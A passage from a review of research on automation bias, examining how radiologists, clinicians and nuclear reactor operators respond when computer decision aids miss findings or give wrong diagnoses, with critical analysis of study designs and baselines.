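That trial included few cancers that the software had missed. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore assembled 60 new cases for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). Thirty of the cases were cancers, and the software had correctly marked only ten of them. Twenty readers from the trial saw the cases with CAD. Their results were so poor that the researchers then showed the same cases to 19 other readers without CAD.

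| Cancers | Recalled with CAD | Recalled without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| No marks at all (9) | 21% | 46% |

The gap was widest, at 25 points, for cancers where the software had marked nothing. However, the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, and the group with CAD also did nine points worse on correctly marked cancers. Missing marks cannot explain that nine-point difference, though it could be chance. If it reflects a general difference between the groups, subtracting it leaves a gap of about 16 points on the unmarked cancers.

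The CAD software missed two-thirds of the cancers, compared with about a third in the original trial, but some readers did not notice the difference. Only ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire afterwards, and four of those thought CAD had missed the same proportion as before.

Alberdi and colleagues thought two explanations were plausible: readers didn't search the films fully, or they saw the findings but dismissed them. The researchers had told readers to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the marks. If readers did so, an unfinished search cannot explain all of the loss in detection.

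A later analysis of the original trial, *CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008), came closer to separating the two errors. It used the paper forms on which readers had marked each suspicious feature and rated it from 1 to 5, and examined 82 cancerous features in the 45 cases that at least one reader had failed to recall. When CAD had not correctly marked a feature, readers using it were 4.7 percentage points less likely to mark the feature themselves and 3.7 points less likely to rate it as suspicious. When CAD had marked it correctly, they were 1.6 points more likely to mark it and 2.0 points more likely to rate it as suspicious.

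Most of the loss therefore occurred before readers put anything on the form. That fits search failure, but a reader who saw a feature and immediately thought it harmless would also have left the form blank. The forms also showed that in about 13.5% of the recalls, with or without CAD, the reader had recalled a woman with cancer because of something other than the cancer, so counting recalls alone can hide a missed tumour.

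### Which readers gained and lost

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, used the same trial to ask whether CAD had opposite effects that averaged out to no change. They measured a reader's skill as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so guessing scores 0 and perfect reading scores 1. They measured a cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without CAD.

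The 44 less skilled readers gained 1.6 percentage points in sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers, while the six most skilled lost 14.5 points on the 15 harder ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). That loss amounts to only about 13 decisions, and the researchers drew the boundaries between the groups after seeing the results. The six were also classed as most skilled partly because of their scores without CAD, and people chosen for a high score tend to do worse the next time. Povyakalo and colleagues argue that this had little influence because skill and sensitivity were not significantly correlated, but that is weak evidence with only 50 readers.

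It is also unclear whether missing marks explain any harm to expert readers. Povyakalo and colleagues found no significant effect when they separately analysed cancers that CAD had marked correctly and those it had not. Their findings are a good reason to test expert readers separately in future trials, but not enough to conclude that CAD harms them.

The evidence is firmer that the software tended to miss the same cancers as the readers. It correctly marked 82% of the easier cancers but only 27% of the harder ones, so readers were most likely to be without a mark on the cancers where they most needed one. The counts behind these percentages add up to four fewer cancers than the total given elsewhere in the paper, but four is too few to explain the difference between the two percentages.

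### CAD in American clinics

Large American studies examined the same generation of software in ordinary practice. A 2007 study covered about 429,000 mammograms at 43 centres. At the seven centres that introduced CAD, sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this change could be due to chance, and the estimate is imprecise because only 156 of the mammograms read with CAD were from women with cancer. Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. A later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms, summarised in NEJM Clinician, found no change in sensitivity and a smaller fall in specificity, from 91.9% to 91.4%.

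Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms read with computer-aided detection (CAD) and 130,000 read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and the difference was not significant. Among radiologists who had worked both ways, however, sensitivity was significantly lower with CAD.

These comparisons make a large overall loss of sensitivity unlikely, but they combine cancers the aid marked with cancers it missed. Gains on marked cancers can hide losses on unmarked ones, as they did in the British trial. The comparisons are also weak evidence about newer AI, which is more accurate and often shows a score. Current screening trials measure the net effect of this newer software.

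### Testing the rival explanations

Readers might recall fewer unmarked cancers because they search less or because they take the missing mark as reassurance about something they have seen. They might also have raised their threshold for recall, so that any finding has to look more suspicious before they act on it. The three explanations predict different results:

| Measurement | Less searching | Missing mark reassures | Higher threshold for every case |
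|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze on the missed cancer | Little or none | Long enough to examine it | Long enough to examine it |
| Recalls of cancers that the aid marked | No fall | No fall | Fall |
| Recalls of healthy women whose images the aid marked | No fall | No fall | Fall |

A higher threshold for recall probably explains part of the two largest effects. In the Nottingham study, recalls fell even for the healthy women whose images the AI had marked. In the 2004 experiment, all 20 readers with CAD failed to recall two particular cancers. Of the 19 readers without it, six recalled one of these cancers and four recalled the other. Senior readers later judged both cancers practically undetectable on the films. The unaided readers were probably reacting to something else in the images, which suggests that they were more willing to recall in general.

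Readers can also search less and raise their threshold for calling a case abnormal at the same time. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support lowered sensitivity by 7% and raised specificity by 28%, as a higher threshold would. Average reading time also fell from 21 seconds to 13, which suggests that readers searched less.

A higher threshold cannot explain the whole pattern, because in the 2008 analysis the same readers identified more of the cancerous features that CAD had marked and fewer of those it had not. This is the best evidence that missing marks themselves cause errors. The effect was only a few percentage points, though, compared with 25 in the 2004 experiment and 32 in the Nottingham study.

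Those two figures are so large partly because the cases were unusually hard. Difficulty alone cannot produce a gap between aided and unaided reading of the same images, but it can widen one, because a missing mark matters only when the reader is in doubt. Fourteen of the cancers in the British trial were so obvious that all 50 readers recalled them both times. The Nottingham figure also applies only to cancers the AI missed. If a program missed one cancer in ten, a fall of 32 points on those cancers would lower overall sensitivity by about three points, before counting any extra cancers its correct marks helped readers find.

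A better experiment would randomise the order of aided and unaided reading and include a group that reads twice without the aid. It would record how long each reader looks at the tumour and ask readers to mark everything they considered, including what they rejected. An aid that withholds uncertain outputs needs the same test, since readers may mistake a missing output for a negative result. In a reactor simulator, researchers could stage a slow leak without any output from the support system and record whether an operator looks at the falling tank level. Because crews talk as they work, the recording might also show whether someone noticed the level and explained it away.

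## Wrong diagnoses accepted by clinicians

Many newer decision aids supply a conclusion, such as a risk category or the name of a disease, whereas a mammogram without marks leaves the reader to reach her own. If the aid's conclusion is wrong, it can lead to a commission error. In experiments that deliberately included wrong advice, the reported harm ranges from a few percentage points to a severe drop in accuracy, and much of that variation depends on what each team used as its comparison.

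### How a wrong suggestion takes hold

In a hypothetical case, an 82-year-old woman arrives short of breath because her heart is failing and fluid has collected in her lungs. A program that reads chest X-rays rates pneumonia as the most likely cause.

If the doctor sees the rating before she examines the patient, pneumonia becomes her first hypothesis. She asks about fever and cough, and may not ask about swollen ankles. She is also more likely to interpret ambiguous evidence as pneumonia, such as a hazy patch on the X-ray that could be infection or fluid. The review *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease?* describes an experiment in which physicians accepted correct suggested diagnoses more readily than they rejected wrong ones. The review suggests that a proposed diagnosis draws physicians towards information that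 confirms it.

Computer advice can also lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis. Suppose she examines a patient and correctly diagnoses heart failure, then sees the computer's rating and changes her mind. This is the strong form of automation bias, since she has already seen the evidence against the advice. Some experiments with pathologists count such reversals by recording a diagnosis before showing the advice. If the advice is on the screen from the start, researchers can't tell whether a doctor who answers wrongly gave up the right diagnosis or never thought of it.

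Suggested diagnoses are also harder to check than marks on an image. A radiologist can check a mark by looking at the marked spot, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez (2026) suggests in *Augmentation or erosion?* that this may be why AI has helped clinicians more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, though nobody has tested this directly. A reactor crew faces a similar problem when an operator support system names a failed component. However, the crew can keep watching the instruments afterwards, and none of the figures in this section come from reactor operators.

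### Radiologists and a simulated AI

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images. Low categories mean the image is normal or shows something harmless, category 3 usually leads to an early repeat scan, and categories 4 and 5 usually lead to a biopsy.

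The radiologists believed that a new AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had simulated the system. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* shows the interface, which included a heatmap (a coloured overlay on the image). The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

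| Readers | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced readers chose the correct category for only two or three of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, about as many as they would have got right by picking one of five categories at random. Very experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, got five or six right.

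These figures don't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because the study didn't measure how readers performed without suggestions. If inexperienced readers would have categorised 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. If they would have managed only 45%, the gain was about 35 points and the loss about 25. The gap between 79.7% and 19.8% combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones, although Sánchez writes that accuracy "fell" from one to the other. The two percentages also come from different mammograms, which may not have been equally difficult.

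Wrong suggestions probably caused a large part of the gap, since trained radiologists should do much better than chance unless the cases are exceptionally hard. The difference between experienced and inexperienced readers is harder to interpret. Experienced readers may have resisted the suggestions better or been more accurate to begin with.

The aid's error rate in the 40 test cases was 30%, far higher than a hospital should see from a system in clinical use. This makes the total number of errors unrealistically high, but it may not exaggerate how often readers follow any one wrong suggestion, since frequent errors can make readers more cautious. However, the readings had no consequences for patients, and radiologists might look harder when a woman's treatment depends on the answer.

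A reader can choose the wrong category without missing a cancer. Inexperienced readers were more likely than the others to follow the simulated AI when it suggested a category that was too high. In practice, that error would send healthy women for extra scans or biopsies. Following a suggestion that was too low could delay treatment, but a score based on exact categories counts both errors equally.

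### Respiratory failure and biased models

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) included a baseline without AI advice in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician worked through nine online cases of acute respiratory failure, with the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinician judged three possible diagnoses separately for each patient: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways).

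Clinicians diagnosed the first two cases without AI, to set a baseline. They had a model's rating of each diagnosis for the next six, and advice from an imaginary colleague for the last. Some of the ratings came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one biased model that rated pneumonia as highly likely whenever the patient was 80 or older.

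The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see explanations with the ratings, in the form of heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used. With a biased model, the heatmap highlighted something irrelevant, such as the low bone density that often comes with old age. The researchers expected clinicians to notice this and disregard the rating.

Clinicians made 73% of the baseline judgements correctly. Their accuracy then changed as follows:

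| Model | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Systematically biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Without explanations, the biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by almost four times as much as the accurate model raised it. Each judgement was in effect a yes or a no, so guessing would be right about half the time. Unaided clinicians scored 23 percentage points above that level, and the biased models removed about half of that advantage.

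Most of the loss was in specificity. Clinicians more often diagnosed a condition that the patient did not have, as one would expect with a model that diagnoses pneumonia in every old patient. This bias harms only old patients. It is hard to detect at the bedside because pneumonia is common in old people, so each rating looks plausible. The errors become obvious only when someone compares the model's ratings across many patients of different ages.

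The explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had made the heatmaps' faults obvious and were surprised that clinicians still relied on the ratings. The clinicians may have ignored the heatmaps, or seen them without understanding them. Malcom and Smith quote Jabbour as saying that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. Hospital clinicians don't usually specialise in reading X-rays, so radiologists might have made better use of the heatmaps. Other forms of explanation could also work better than heatmaps.

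The loss is much smaller than the gap in Dratsch's mammography experiment, partly because the two are measured from different baselines. In Jabbour's study, the equivalent gap, between accurate and biased models without explanations, is 14.2 points, still far below the 37 to 60 points in Dratsch's. Several other differences between the studies could account for the rest. Jabbour's clinicians had a history and laboratory results to weigh against the model's rating, and a bias towards pneumonia could leave their judgements about the other two conditions intact. Dratsch's radiologists had to choose an exact category, so they were less likely to be right by luck.

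In Jabbour's study, the two unaided cases used as the baseline always came first, so clinicians who grew tired or careless would have done worse on later cases regardless of the model's advice. But clinicians improved with the accurate model over the same stretch of cases, so fatigue is unlikely to explain the 11-point loss. The study took place online and its participants were younger than average, so the size of the loss in hospital practice is uncertain.

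### Wrong readings of heart traces

Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) gave residents (doctors in specialist training) heart traces with and without the computer's printed interpretation. On traces where the interpretation was wrong, the residents got 57% of the findings right without it and 48% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The computer's wrong interpretation had a clearer effect on how often residents agreed with it. Residents who had not seen it made the same error about a third of the time, compared with about two thirds for those who had. Counting only the residents who agreed with the computer would therefore have overstated the number of errors it caused by roughly a factor of two.

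Some evidence also comes from patient care. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, and 10% of all cases led to unnecessary treatment with drugs that control the rhythm or prevent clots, both of which can cause serious harm.

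Clinicians rejected three quarters of those wrong readings, a much better record than most of the experiments suggest. A doctor can check this diagnosis by looking at the trace directly below the printed interpretation, and many doctors know that the software makes this mistake. But there was no comparison with clinicians working without the computer's interpretation, so the figure does not show how many of the accepted errors the computer caused.

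### Flawed advice from a language model

Language models give advice in fluent prose, often with reasons, and a wrong answer can read as well as a right one. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for a randomised trial to measure how such advice affects physicians. The resulting preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports that the participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included practice in judging a model's output critically.

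Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. One group received the recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. They meant these errors to be subtle but recognisable to a trained doctor, according to the trial's registry entry on MedPath.

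Sánchez reports that the 44 physicians were split between the two groups, and that those who received the flawed recommendations reasoned less accurately. Both groups worked on the same cases, so differences in case difficulty cannot explain the result, though they might in the mammography study. Physicians were also free to ignore the model, which is closer to how they would use it at work.

The trial had no group that worked without the model. Physicians in the flawed-advice group received three misleading recommendations and missed three that might have helped them, so some of the difference between the groups may reflect the missing help rather than harm from the bad advice. Sánchez points out that every participant had taken the course, so the trial shows that 20 hours of training did not eliminate the harm, but not whether training reduced it.

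Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) measured acceptance directly in a later pilot study, *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. They recruited 59 registered nurses and nine physicians through a paid online panel. Participants read 21 short cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model, and accepted or rejected each recommendation. The researchers had made 11 of the 21 wrong.

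Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16%). The researchers counted all 50 unrecorded decisions as rejections. Excluding these decisions, participants accepted 52% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 13% of the correct ones.

These results occurred even though participants learned after every case whether the recommendation had been correct, and gained or lost points accordingly. By the end, they had seen the model fail more often than it succeeded. They also had some sense of which advice was poor. Before learning the answer, they trusted wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than correct ones on a seven-point scale, after adjustment for other factors.

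Average trust can be low and acceptance frequent even if nobody accepts advice they distrust. If half the participants trust a wrong recommendation and accept it, while the other half distrust and reject it, average trust falls but acceptance is still 50%. Choudhury and colleagues did not test how each participant's trust related to their decision, and they do not claim that participants recognised the errors they accepted.

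The 50% figure is also a poor measure of over-reliance, because the study did not record what participants would have diagnosed on their own. Nurses assess patients and decide when to call for help, but most do not make the final diagnosis. A nurse who accepts a plausible wrong diagnosis may not know enough to see the error, as was true of some of Tsai's residents even without the computer. Participants also had to answer yes or no, whereas a clinician at work could accept part of the advice, order a test or ask a colleague. The researchers did not check participants' credentials, and their analysis included only 68 of the 113 people who took part.

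### Outcomes that contradicted the advice

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether clinicians who follow bad advice eventually notice when patients don't respond as predicted. In two online experiments with a total of 223 physicians, each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

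The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers took the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct rating, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

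| | High-sensitivity label | Low-sensitivity label |
|---|---|---|
| **Effective drug (105 physicians)** | | |
| Patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Effectiveness rating (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| **Useless drug (118 physicians)** | | |
| Patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The physicians' own choices made the false labels look true. At the rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 labelled as having low sensitivity. The whole difference arises because physicians gave the drug less often to the low-sensitivity group. To discover this, a physician would have to compare only the treated patients in each group, who recovered equally often.

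Even that comparison would not have given one physician a conclusive answer. The average participant treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With numbers that small, chance could easily produce a 15-point gap in observed recovery rates even if the true rates were equal. A physician who began with good reason to trust the classification could sensibly keep some of that trust after 60 patients. Vinas and colleagues also acknowledge that the participants' behaviour may have been reasonable deference in an unfamiliar situation. Physicians work within established classifications and protocols, and the participants did not know the disease or whether anyone had validated the AI.

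Small samples explain the ratings of the useless drug much less well. An average physician saw about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients recover at the same rate, yet rated the drug at 67.6 for one patient group and 47.2 for the other. Some participants may have rated how often treated patients recovered, without subtracting those who would have recovered anyway. The ratings for patients labelled highly sensitive are close to 70 in both experiments, which fits this explanation.

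Participants might have believed that the drug worked even without the AI's labels. People often credit useless treatments when most patients recover on their own, and the experiments had no group without labels. The labels do explain the gap of about 20 points between the "highly sensitive" patients and the others, because the two groups were otherwise identical. It is less clear that the gap had anything to do with AI. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among ordinary internet users, using a classification that was not presented as AI-based. In the new study, physicians who considered the AI more reliable, or who viewed AI more favourably, did not show a significantly larger gap than other physicians.

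Bad advice may also continue to influence people after it stops. In one experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its characteristic errors when they later classified items alone. They also extended the bias to ambiguous items, which suggests that they had learned a wrong rule from the AI. If so, switching off a faulty aid would not immediately undo its effects. However, the experiment used an artificial task and does not show how long such errors would last in a clinic.

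### Dermatologists who relied on themselves

Küper and colleagues (2025) found much less reliance on AI among 223 dermatologists who classified images. According to Choudhury and colleagues' summary of the study, the dermatologists followed correct advice more than wrong advice, but mostly kept to their own judgement.

Expertise in the task is one plausible reason, since people who can't judge advice independently have little choice but to rely on it. Dermatologists classify skin lesions every day and can compare a suggestion with their own answer. The physicians in Vinas's study had never heard of the disease they were treating, and most of Choudhury's participants were nurses judging diagnoses.

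When clinicians see the advice may also matter. In studies that score self-reliance, participants usually answer before seeing the advice. If the dermatologists worked this way, the AI could not have influenced their first hypothesis, only led them to change it. In most of the other experiments, clinicians saw the advice together with the case.

Studies also measure reliance differently, so the same behaviour can produce very different percentages. Suppose a doctor receives wrong advice on 100 cases. Before seeing the advice, she had made the same wrong diagnosis in 30 cases and the right one in 70. She then abandons 14 of her right diagnoses and accepts the advice instead. A study that counts all the wrong advice she accepted would report 44% (30 + 14 of 100 cases), while one that counts only the right diagnoses she abandoned would report 20% (14 of 70). Choudhury's 50% is the first kind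 of figure, so it cannot be compared directly with a measure of how often specialists change their minds.

Clinicians can also make mistakes by relying too little on good advice. Sánchez reviews a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. They scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance, while the model alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or asked the model poor questions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found reports of clinicians accepting wrong recommendations, but also of clinicians dismissing alerts and losing trust sharply after seeing an error.

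Specialist training does not reliably protect against wrong advice, as Dratsch's very experienced radiologists showed. Gaube and colleagues (2021) tested radiologists and physicians with less expertise in radiology, and found that inaccurate advice made physicians' diagnoses less accurate. Choudhury and colleagues note that substantial subgroups of both kinds of doctor repeatedly followed wrong advice. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice did similar harm whether physicians believed it came from an AI or from a human expert. Much of the problem may therefore come from how people take advice from any source, although a faulty program can give the same bad advice to far more clinicians than a mistaken colleague can.

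Gaube's subgroups also complicate the comparison with dermatologists. A low average rate of following wrong advice could mean that every doctor follows it occasionally, or that a few follow it nearly every time and the rest almost never. A hospital that monitors only the average could not distinguish these cases or identify the doctors who had stopped checking the advice.

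## Diagnostic aids for reactor operators

Researchers have hardly studied how reactor operators respond when a computer gives them a wrong diagnosis. No published experiment appears to have given licensed crews a wrong diagnosis from an AI system and counted how many followed it. The nuclear studies mostly test whether an aid helps when it works. The best evidence about wrong advice comes from laboratory simulations of other industrial processes, and the participants in the most detailed of these studies were engineering students.

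### From sensor signals to a procedure

Suppose water begins to leak slowly from a pipe that feeds the reactor's cooling circuit. No alarm has sounded, because no reading has reached its limit. An operator support system takes several steps to identify the fault.

A diagnostic aid reads signals such as flow, pressure and tank level, and checks whether they are credible. If three sensors measure the same level and one drifts away from the other two, the software can flag that sensor before its reading distorts the diagnosis. It then looks for a fault that would explain the readings. A rule-based system applies rules written by engineers, for example that a pipe is leaking if more water enters it than leaves it. A classifier learns the typical pattern of each fault from many examples, usually from a simulator. It scores and ranks every fault on its list.

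*Computerized Operator Support Systems to Aid Decision Making in Nuclear Power Plants* (2015) proposed software that would also help the crew correct the fault and monitor the recovery, but only by giving advice. Idaho National Laboratory later built a prototype, which Ulrich, Lew and colleagues (2017) describe in *Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)*. In one example, the prototype warned of a fault in a turbine control valve because the turbine pressure did not match the valve's position and the steam flow.

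After a diagnosis, the crew has to find the matching procedure. Large reactors have many abnormal operating procedures for disturbances that have not yet become emergencies, and each has entry conditions that define when the crew should use it. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, designed a screen for this step. A yellow panel shows the leading diagnosis and the number of the matching procedure. Other panels show the time left before an automatic shutdown, the plant systems that contributed most to the diagnosis, and whether each of the procedure's entry conditions is true or false, in a table. If the operator selects the diagnosis, the screen lists the other candidates with a confidence level for each. A button opens the procedure.

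The table of entry conditions is a useful check because it compares instrument readings with fixed limits and does not depend on the classifier's ranking. But a faulty sensor can mislead both the table and the classifier, and similar faults may meet many of the same conditions. The other candidates are less prominent, and an operator in a hurry can go straight from the yellow panel to the procedure without opening the list. The screen shows a sensor problem only when the software has found one, so it looks the same whether the sensors are sound or the software has missed a fault. Cho and Lee plan to test the design with operators in a simulator.

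Future systems may also explain their diagnoses in prose. According to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*, engineers at Argonne National Laboratory have combined generative AI with PRO-AID, the diagnostic tool used in the Idaho prototype. Clear explanations could help a crew check a diagnosis, but the risk of explanations that read well and are wrong is as great here as in medicine.

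### Faults that are not on the list

Developers cannot train a classifier on everything that could go wrong in a plant, so a crew may one day face a fault that the software has never met. Lee (2024), in *Normal State Detection Capability of an Operator Support System*, worked out what the screen would show. The answer depends on which states the software can recognise:

| The software recognises | Screen during a listed fault | Screen during an unlisted fault | Screen in normal operation |
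|---|---|---|---|
| Some faults, no normal states | Name of the fault | Nothing | Nothing |
| Some faults, some normal states | Name of the fault | "Unknown" | "Normal" or "unknown" |
| Some faults, all normal states | Name of the fault | "Unknown" | "Normal" |

Lee expects most systems to recognise only faults. Their screens would be empty both in normal operation and during an unlisted fault, so a crew could take an empty screen to mean that the plant is healthy. The Idaho prototype encouraged this interpretation because its warning area stayed dormant when it detected no fault, and Ulrich and colleagues describe the dormant area as indicating a normal operating state.

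Lee considers it a more serious problem if the software recognises only some normal states. "Unknown" could then mean either a fault or normal operation, which would confuse the crew and reduce their trust. That worry is reasonable, but an empty screen probably carries a greater risk of an omission error, because "unknown" at least gives the crew a reason to look at the instruments.

Lee prefers software that recognises every normal state, so that "unknown" always means an unlisted fault. For crews to trust that message, the software would have to recognise normal states almost perfectly. Suppose an unlisted fault is present in 1 of every 10,000 checks, and the software fails to recognise 1 normal state in 1,000. Over 10,000 checks, it would show "unknown" about ten times when nothing was wrong and once for a real fault. Crews would soon learn that "unknown" usually means nothing is wrong,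 as they do with any alarm that is mostly false.

The software could also give an unlisted fault the name of a listed one, which Lee's three cases leave out. Many classifiers convert their scores into percentages with this formula:

confidence in fault i = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)]

Here sᵢ is the score for fault i, and n is the number of faults on the list. The percentages always add up to 100, whether or not any of the listed faults fits. Suppose the list has three faults. A familiar kind of leak produces scores of 9, 6 and 5, while a fault outside the list produces 2, −1 and −2. The unlisted fault matches everything on the list poorly, but the gaps between the scores are the same, so the software reports 94% confidence in its leading diagnosis both times. Developers can add a separate test that rejects unfamiliar patterns, but that test will also make mistakes.

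The software may fail to recognize even a listed fault. Cho and Lee note that instrument faults can disturb diagnostic models, and that models may lose accuracy because data from a real plant differ from the simulator data used in training. A high score in a simulator test is therefore weak evidence that the software would be accurate in a plant.

*Human System Interface Design Considerations for Adding an Operator Support System* (Lee, 2026) recommends that designers specify exactly which events a system can diagnose and in which plant conditions. For instance, a system for emergencies typically begins its diagnosis only after the reactor has shut down. Crews who know these limits have a reason not to trust an empty screen, but they would have to remember the limits during a disturbance.

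Lee also advises that, when speed is critical, operators should not have to finish their own diagnosis before seeing the computer's. The screen should instead draw attention to the computer's result at once. This could save minutes, but the crew would see the computer's answer before forming their own view, which carries the same risk as it does for doctors. Lee offers this as design advice and has no data on whether that risk is greater than the risk of delay.

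### Experiments with reactor operators

In 1983, 28 reactor operators had to set up a piping system to inject coolant and stop a temperature rise in a simulated reactor. An early computer aid called a response tree was meant to help them find a working route for the coolant when components had failed. *Response tree evaluation* reports that the aid made no measurable difference to their performance. The experiment provides little evidence about diagnosis, because the aid was for routing coolant, but it shows that sensible-looking advice may not improve performance.

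In the spring of 1991, researchers at Halden in Norway tested DISKET, a rule-based expert system from the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute, with nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator of a pressurised water reactor. According to *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System*, operators made better diagnoses with DISKET, and their searches were narrower, more direct and more focused than those of operators without it.

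A narrow search saves time if the aid has pointed to the right part of the plant, but otherwise the operator may never reach the reading that would reveal the mistake. The narrower search seen in the experiment could therefore explain the better diagnoses and also lead to a future commission error. Radiologists' attention narrowed in a similar way when software marked their images. Ulrich and colleagues ran two simulator studies of the Idaho prototype, with three licensed crews in total, and also list "cognitive tunneling" among the issues in the second study. The term usually means that attention narrows to one problem or display at the expense of others.

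Sassen, Buiël and Hoegee (1994) built a monitoring and diagnosis system for a simulated nuclear plant and tested it in *A laboratory evaluation of a human operator support system*. They worried that such aids might leave operators with too little to do if they only followed advice, or too much if they also had to understand and check another system. Operators who used the system did better than a control group in a model of an ordinary control room, both on malfunctions with several causes and on malfunctions they had not practised in training.

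The result for unpractised malfunctions is encouraging because crews cannot rehearse every fault. But a fault that is new to the operator may still be familiar to the software, and an aid can help most when the software has the right answer and the operator has none ready. If the fault is new to both, the software may give the operator a wrong answer. The aided group's better performance does not show that they would cope with that.

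*Development of an expert system for abnormal operating procedures* compared operators' original way of diagnosing faults with one that included an expert system. It found that the system made diagnosis easier and reduced errors by quickly suggesting likely procedures. Together with the DISKET and Sassen studies, this makes it plausible that a good aid improves diagnosis in a control room. As in radiology, studies still need to report results separately for the faults that an aid gets wrong.

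### Wrong advice in simulated process control

Laboratory studies of process control have deliberately included wrong advice, which most of the nuclear studies lack. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) had participants run a simulated environmental control process and diagnose its faults. The aid worked perfectly for several trials, and then one group received no advice while another received wrong advice. A control group never had an aid.

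Correct advice made diagnosis faster and more accurate and reduced workload. All three measures worsened when the aid failed. Participants given wrong advice lost much more accuracy than those whose aid disappeared, but those without the aid took longer. A likely reason for both differences is that participants without advice still had to find an answer, whereas the others already had one.

An aid that gives no advice is not necessarily safe in a control room, where the crew may depend on the same software to alert them that something is wrong. Wickens and colleagues conclude that an aid should show when its confidence is lower. That would help in doubtful cases, but not when a fault is missing from the software's list and the software gives a wrong diagnosis with 94% confidence.

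Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded what people checked before they followed wrong advice. Their participants were engineering students in their twenties and early thirties who had never done the task before. They supervised a simulated life-support system that controlled oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity in a space capsule. When a fault set off the main alarm, they had to identify it and order the right repair. Meanwhile, they recorded carbon dioxide levels every minute and clicked an icon whenever it appeared.

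Values such as tank levels and flows stayed hidden until a participant clicked on them, and each then appeared for ten seconds. The researchers could therefore log which values a participant had opened and compare them with those needed to confirm the diagnosis. The needed values provide the standard that Moray and Inagaki had asked for in research on complacency.

The first experiment had 56 participants. After several hours of training and a test, 14 worked without an aid and 42 used one of three versions of it. All three diagnosed the fault, and two also recommended or carried out the repair steps. The researchers warned participants that the aid was reliable but not perfect and told them to check it. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly before it got one wrong.

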